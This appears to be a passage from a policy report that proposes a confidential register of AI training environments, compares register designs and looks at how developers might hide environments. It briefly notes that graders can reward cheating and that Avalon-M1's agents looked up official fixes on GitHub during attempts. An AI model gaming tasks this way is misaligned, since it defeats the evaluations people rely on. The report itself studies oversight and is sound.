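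Early compliance with the public summary requirement was poor. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

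California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets and disclose whether they used synthetic data, as CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic covered all 12 of the law's categories without naming a dataset, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Google posted one brief statement for products ranging from Search to Gemini, as Shen, Liu and colleagues note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Because environments are programs rather than datasets, a developer could probably comply by mentioning synthetic data without disclosing the environments that helped produce it. The AI company xAI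 has sued to block the law.

A federal bill, H.R. 8094, has the same gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require a summary of the sources of training data, which it defines as "the data on which such foundation model was trained". The bill mentions reinforcement learning only in its instructions for counting computing power. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in March 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

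These measures are about where content came from, but an environment generates new content as the model acts, and its grader determines what the model learns from that content. Adding the word "environments" to any of them therefore wouldn't be enough. A useful rule would have to require the fields in the minimal entry, especially the tools, turn limit, network access and reward.

### Three designs for a register

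No regulator appears to have tried a register of training environments, so a comparison of designs has to rest on how developers work now.

A regulator could encourage developers to use a voluntary public hub. This would cost very little, and outsiders could run the environments and report false descriptions. But a hub would miss most of the environments that vendors sell under exclusive contracts. It might also attract few entries, since even a legal duty in the EU produced only five summaries in its first five months, before anyone could enforce it.

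Under a compulsory confidential register, developers would have to list every training environment, in any format that supplied the common fields, and hand over the original code on request. They would need to search the settings of their training runs, which should turn up many environments that staff had forgotten, but a developer willing to lie could still leave out the simulated company. At half an hour and $50 per entry, describing the 147 environments in Avalon-M1's audits would cost about $7,350.

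A training gate would go further by building the rule into the training software. The trainer would accept rollouts only from registered environments, and would log anything else as an exception. It could work like this:

1. The developer submits an environment's entry and content hashes, and the register automatically returns an identifier.
2. Before a run, a program called the launcher computes the hashes of the package, container image and settings. It starts the environment under the identifier that they match.
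3. When an attempt ends, the launcher signs a label containing the identifier, the task, the score and a hash of the rollout.
4. The gate, a program in front of the trainer, checks the signature, looks up the identifier in the register, and recomputes the rollout's hash.
5. If everything matches, the gate passes the rollout to the trainer and adds it to that environment's total.
6. If anything fails to match, the gate rejects the rollout or admits it as an exception. For an exception, it saves a copy along with the source, the reason, and the name of the person who approved it.
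7. After the run, the inspector receives the totals and the exceptions.

If a team had written the simulated company as a rollout function and forgotten to register it, its rollouts would reach the gate without valid labels. The inspector would see thousands of exceptions from one source. The inspector would also see from the totals that the developer had listed the tax calculator but never used it.

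Shen and colleagues describe related research into proving that every update used only a dataset fixed before training. The gate fixes the environments instead.

For the gate to work, an inspector would have to trust three things about the system, most importantly that every route to the model's weights passes through the gate. A developer could run a second trainer without a gate, or rewrite hidden rollouts as ordinary documents and add them to the fine-tuning data. So the gate would have to check every batch, and a signed record of updates, as in Training Witnesses, would have to connect those batches to the released model.

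The inspector would also have to trust that the developer couldn't copy the launcher's signing key, because anyone with the key could label a rollout however they liked. Secure hardware could protect it, but MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements cautions that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.)

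Finally, the registered software has to be the environment the model is actually working in. A registered shell with internet access could connect to the simulated company on another server and relay its responses. Every hash would match, and the gate would attribute the rollouts to an ordinary shell. The gate couldn't detect this, though network logs or a replay might.

| Design | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
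|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary public hub | False descriptions that outsiders notice | Anything a developer prefers not to publish | Hosting |
| Compulsory confidential register | Many honest omissions, and false entries once an inspector tests them | Environments that a developer deliberately hides | Developers' time and trained inspectors |
| Training gate | Rollouts without a valid label, and listed environments that nobody used | Training that bypasses the gate, and software hidden behind a registered environment | Secure software or hardware, and delays when a check fails |

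The confidential register is the best place to start, because nobody has built the gate and it wouldn't work without a register. A regulator could then require the largest developers to run a gate that logs unregistered rollouts but doesn't reject them, so that a bug would produce a messy log instead of stopping an expensive training run.

Exceptions need a limit for each source as well as for the whole run. If a run used two million rollouts and the rule exempted 1 per cent, the developer could take all 20,000 exempt rollouts from one hidden environment, which might be enough to teach the model a new skill.

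### Who registers, and how soon

Existing measures set very different thresholds. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's transparency duties begin above $10^{23}$ training operations, and the act treats models above $10^{25}$ as posing systemic risk. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would cover companies whose model meets any of four tests: more than $10^{26}$ operations, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or strong performance on tasks that could pose a significant risk. The last test includes models that someone could easily modify to perform that well, much like Aguirre's definition of "passive".

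Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But MIRI calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it is especially poor for agents because a developer can add agent training to somebody else's model with little extra computing. The House bill counts computing "used by the entity", so a company that downloaded an open model and turned it into an agent might count only its own small share. For example, fine-tuning on recorded rollouts made a small Qwen model much better at simulated business work and probably took far less than $10^{23}$ operations.

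A test based on performance would cover more of these agents, but developers would only learn the result after training, when old versions of the environments may no longer exist. A sensible compromise would require any company that has trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations to register the environments for all its models, including those below that threshold. Other companies that train agents would keep the same records and submit them if a model turned out to be highly capable.

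Companies that build on existing models need a separate rule. The European Commission's template lets a company that modifies a model report only the content it added, as long as it names the original model. A register could use the same approach, which would let an inspector trace an agent's training back through several companies.

The EU template's update deadlines are too far apart for environments. Developers who keep training a model must update their summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. Describing each of Avalon-M1's 305 environment fixes by hand would cost only about $15,250 at $50 each, but waiting for an official to approve each one could delay training for weeks.

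The register should therefore issue receipts automatically and let most descriptions follow later. For example, developers could submit the hash of each new version before using it and describe the changes within 30 days. However, they would have to describe a new tool, a longer turn limit, wider network access or a different reward before training with it. A version that corrects a spelling mistake would then need only a hash before use, while one that adds a web browser to the accountant's spreadsheet would also need a description.

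Small experiments need an exemption. Researchers may try an environment on a small model for an afternoon and then delete everything, and registering every such test would bury the important entries. The exemption should apply only if the developer discards the weights and doesn't use the rollouts to train another model. The developer should still keep an automatic log, because a successful experiment can become the starting point for a product.

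The exemption shouldn't depend on whether the developer sells the model. A developer must publish the EU summary when it puts a model on the market, so a lab could train a very capable agent for its own research without ever having to publish the summary.

### Penalties for leaving something out

The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the summary rules. California's Assembly Bill 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and the state law that would probably apply to violations sets civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, according to Shen and colleagues.

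Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion is deciding whether to omit an environment and thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. Its expected loss would be €15 million from the maximum EU fine, but only $125 from one California penalty. The California figure would be higher if a court counted each omitted environment or each day as a separate violation.

Developers may also have strong reasons to say nothing. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest disclosure can expose a company to a copyright or privacy lawsuit that costs far more than the penalty for silence. For example, a developer that lists its copy of a shopping site may face a legal complaint from the shop. The penalty for an omission has to outweigh the risk of a lawsuit, and keeping the register confidential would reduce that risk.

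A rule should penalise padding as well as omissions, because punishing only omissions would encourage developers to list too much. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame labels on food. After the United States began requiring them, reports of sesame as an ingredient increased, because companies were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting. A developer could similarly list thousands of environments it had barely used, which would make the simulated company hard to spot.

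Developers who promptly correct an honest mistake should face a small fine or none. Otherwise, a manager who discovered a forgotten environment two months after filing would have reason to keep quiet. Developers who truthfully declare that the origin of a purchased dataset is unknown should be treated just as leniently. The heaviest fines should be for people who knew about an environment and hid it.

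### What the public could see

In its lawsuit, xAI calls California's law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that it violates constitutional protections for property and speech. A public register of complete environments would probably face a similar challenge in the United States, and the argument would be stronger because an environment reveals much more than a general summary. Rivals can learn from the prompts and graders which skills a developer is working on and how it teaches them.

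Complete secrecy would also have drawbacks. Shen and colleagues recommend giving useful information to intermediaries, such as academics and journalists, who can interpret technical disclosures for everyone else. Outside experts with access might also notice that a common type of grader rewards cheating.

The House bill's two tiers of disclosure are a reasonable template. Companies would publish some information and give the FTC more, and would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. For environments, the public part could include the number of entries of each type, the kinds of tools and graders, the longest turn limit, and whether the model had live internet access. The code, prompts, answers and vendors' names would stay confidential.

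Publishing the tasks themselves could damage later tests. Developers train models on large parts of the web, so a public task and its answer may enter a future model's training data, and the model could then score well on that task from memory. Agents with internet access can also look up answers during an attempt, as Avalon-M1's agents did when they downloaded official fixes from GitHub. Even a confidential task can spoil a test if an inspector later uses it to measure what a model trained on that task has learned.

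A confidential register could help protect safety tests, because the regulator could compare their tasks with those in registered environments and warn the testers about any overlap. Hashes would find only exact copies. To find reworded tasks, the regulator would need to read the text or have a language model compare the tasks.

### Depositing hashes before opening files

Developers may not trust a regulator with all their environments, since one break-in could expose several companies' work. They could deposit only hashes at first. When a developer begins using an environment, its software combines the files with a long random number, computes a hash of the result, and sends the hash to the register, which records the date. The developer keeps the files and the random number. If an inspector later asks to see the environment, the developer hands over both, and the inspector recomputes the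 hash. A match shows that the files have not changed since the deposit.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing what is in short files. Without it, someone who suspected that a settings file contained only `network: live` or `network: none` could hash both versions and see which one matched.

A deposit doesn't show that the developer trained a model in those files. The accountant's developer could deposit two versions of the spreadsheet, one with a browser and one without, then train in the first and open the second for the inspector. To prevent this, the training log has to include the deposited hash with each rollout, and the inspector should use that log to choose which deposits to open.

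The developer must also keep the files, because nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. The European Commission's Code of Practice asks signatories to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, and a register could set the same period. If a developer can't produce a deposited file, the regulator should treat the entry as missing. Otherwise, developers could easily avoid inspection by deleting awkward files.

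The register should hold a confidential description of every environment from the start, not just a hash. An inspector who received 5,000 hashes and nothing else couldn't tell which ones belonged to hacking exercises and which to arithmetic quizzes. The code can stay with the developer until an inspector asks for it.

### Objections to disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues identify three common failures in data transparency policy. One is the specification gap, the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. Existing laws clearly have this gap. The EU summary and Assembly Bill 2013 mainly serve people concerned about copyright, privacy and data quality, and a 400-word description of training won't show whether a model practised running a company on its own.

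A register of environments could narrow this gap, because tool lists, turn limits and graders are directly relevant to autonomy and generality. Some of the gap would remain, since scaffolding can turn a model with no declared environments into an agent.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the rules require and what officials can check. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels in the United States. In 1994, random samples showed that 48 per cent of products gave the wrong amounts of vitamins A and C, and federal agencies later stopped verifying labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

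Claims about environments are easier to check than many claims about data. An inspector can run the spreadsheet environment and see whether it includes a browser, but can't query a model to find out whether the people in its training data consented. Omissions from a list of environments, however, are as hard to detect as omissions from a list of data. Shen and colleagues advise against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify unless the law also creates a way to check them. A duty to provide a full list therefore needs inspections and protection for informants from the start.

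Inspecting registered environments also takes staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 30 developers each registered 147 environments and an inspector spent one day on each environment, the work would take 4,410 days. That is more than half of what 36 people can do in a year of 220 working days, and they already have other duties. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories of an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) say that the act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

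The impact gap arises when a disclosure changes nobody's behaviour. Consumers may not understand it, may have no better product to choose, or may not put enough pressure on companies. This is less of a problem for a confidential register, because its readers are trained inspectors who can refuse a licence or order further tests. But a developer could technically comply and still overwhelm the inspectors by filing 10,000 entries with descriptions such as "general office work", so the regulator should define the required fields precisely and reject vague entries.

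Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little control over many of the definitions it enforces, and that companies still partly decide what counts as compliance or safety. A register would have the same problem unless the regulator defined what counts as one environment.

### Finding omissions through inspections and insiders

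MIRI describes several ways to check whether a country is secretly training AI. Inspectors could re-run logged work, visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Patterns of power use and network traffic might also distinguish training from ordinary use. MIRI notes that some of these methods would be excessive within one country, because companies are usually less willing than rival states to break the law.

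These methods are better at finding hidden training than at identifying the environment used. To find undeclared environments, an inspector visiting a developer should look at the settings of recent training runs, the bills for the servers that host environments, and payments to outside companies. A large payment to a firm that builds simulated offices would be hard to explain if the declaration listed only spreadsheets and a calculator.

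A regulator could also make vendors report their sales and check those reports against buyers' declarations, much as tax authorities compare what employers say they paid with what workers say they earned. Each vendor could report the buyer and the content hash of every environment it sold, and the regulator would ask the buyer about any that were missing from its declarations. Some omissions would have innocent explanations, such as a lab buying an environment and never using it. The check would miss environments that developers built themselves, because they would have no sales record.

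Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading labs, according to Martino Lena. These teams could follow a project for months and talk to the people building it, which might reveal in-house environments that a short visit would miss. But the lab would still control which meetings and files the teams could see, and team members who worked beside the same lab staff for years might become reluctant to challenge them.

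Like Baker and colleagues, MIRI recommends whistleblower programmes, which have exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries, and suggests interviewing insiders. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has already launched a whistleblower tool. To cover environments, the tool would need to accept reports from contractors as well as employees, since an outside programmer may have written the tasks for a simulated company.

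A compulsory register would make these reports much easier to act on. If someone told the AI Office today that a lab had trained a model to run a simulated company, they would be describing something no rule requires the lab to disclose. With a register, an inspector could search the lab's declaration for that environment and, if it was missing, ask for the training logs the same day.
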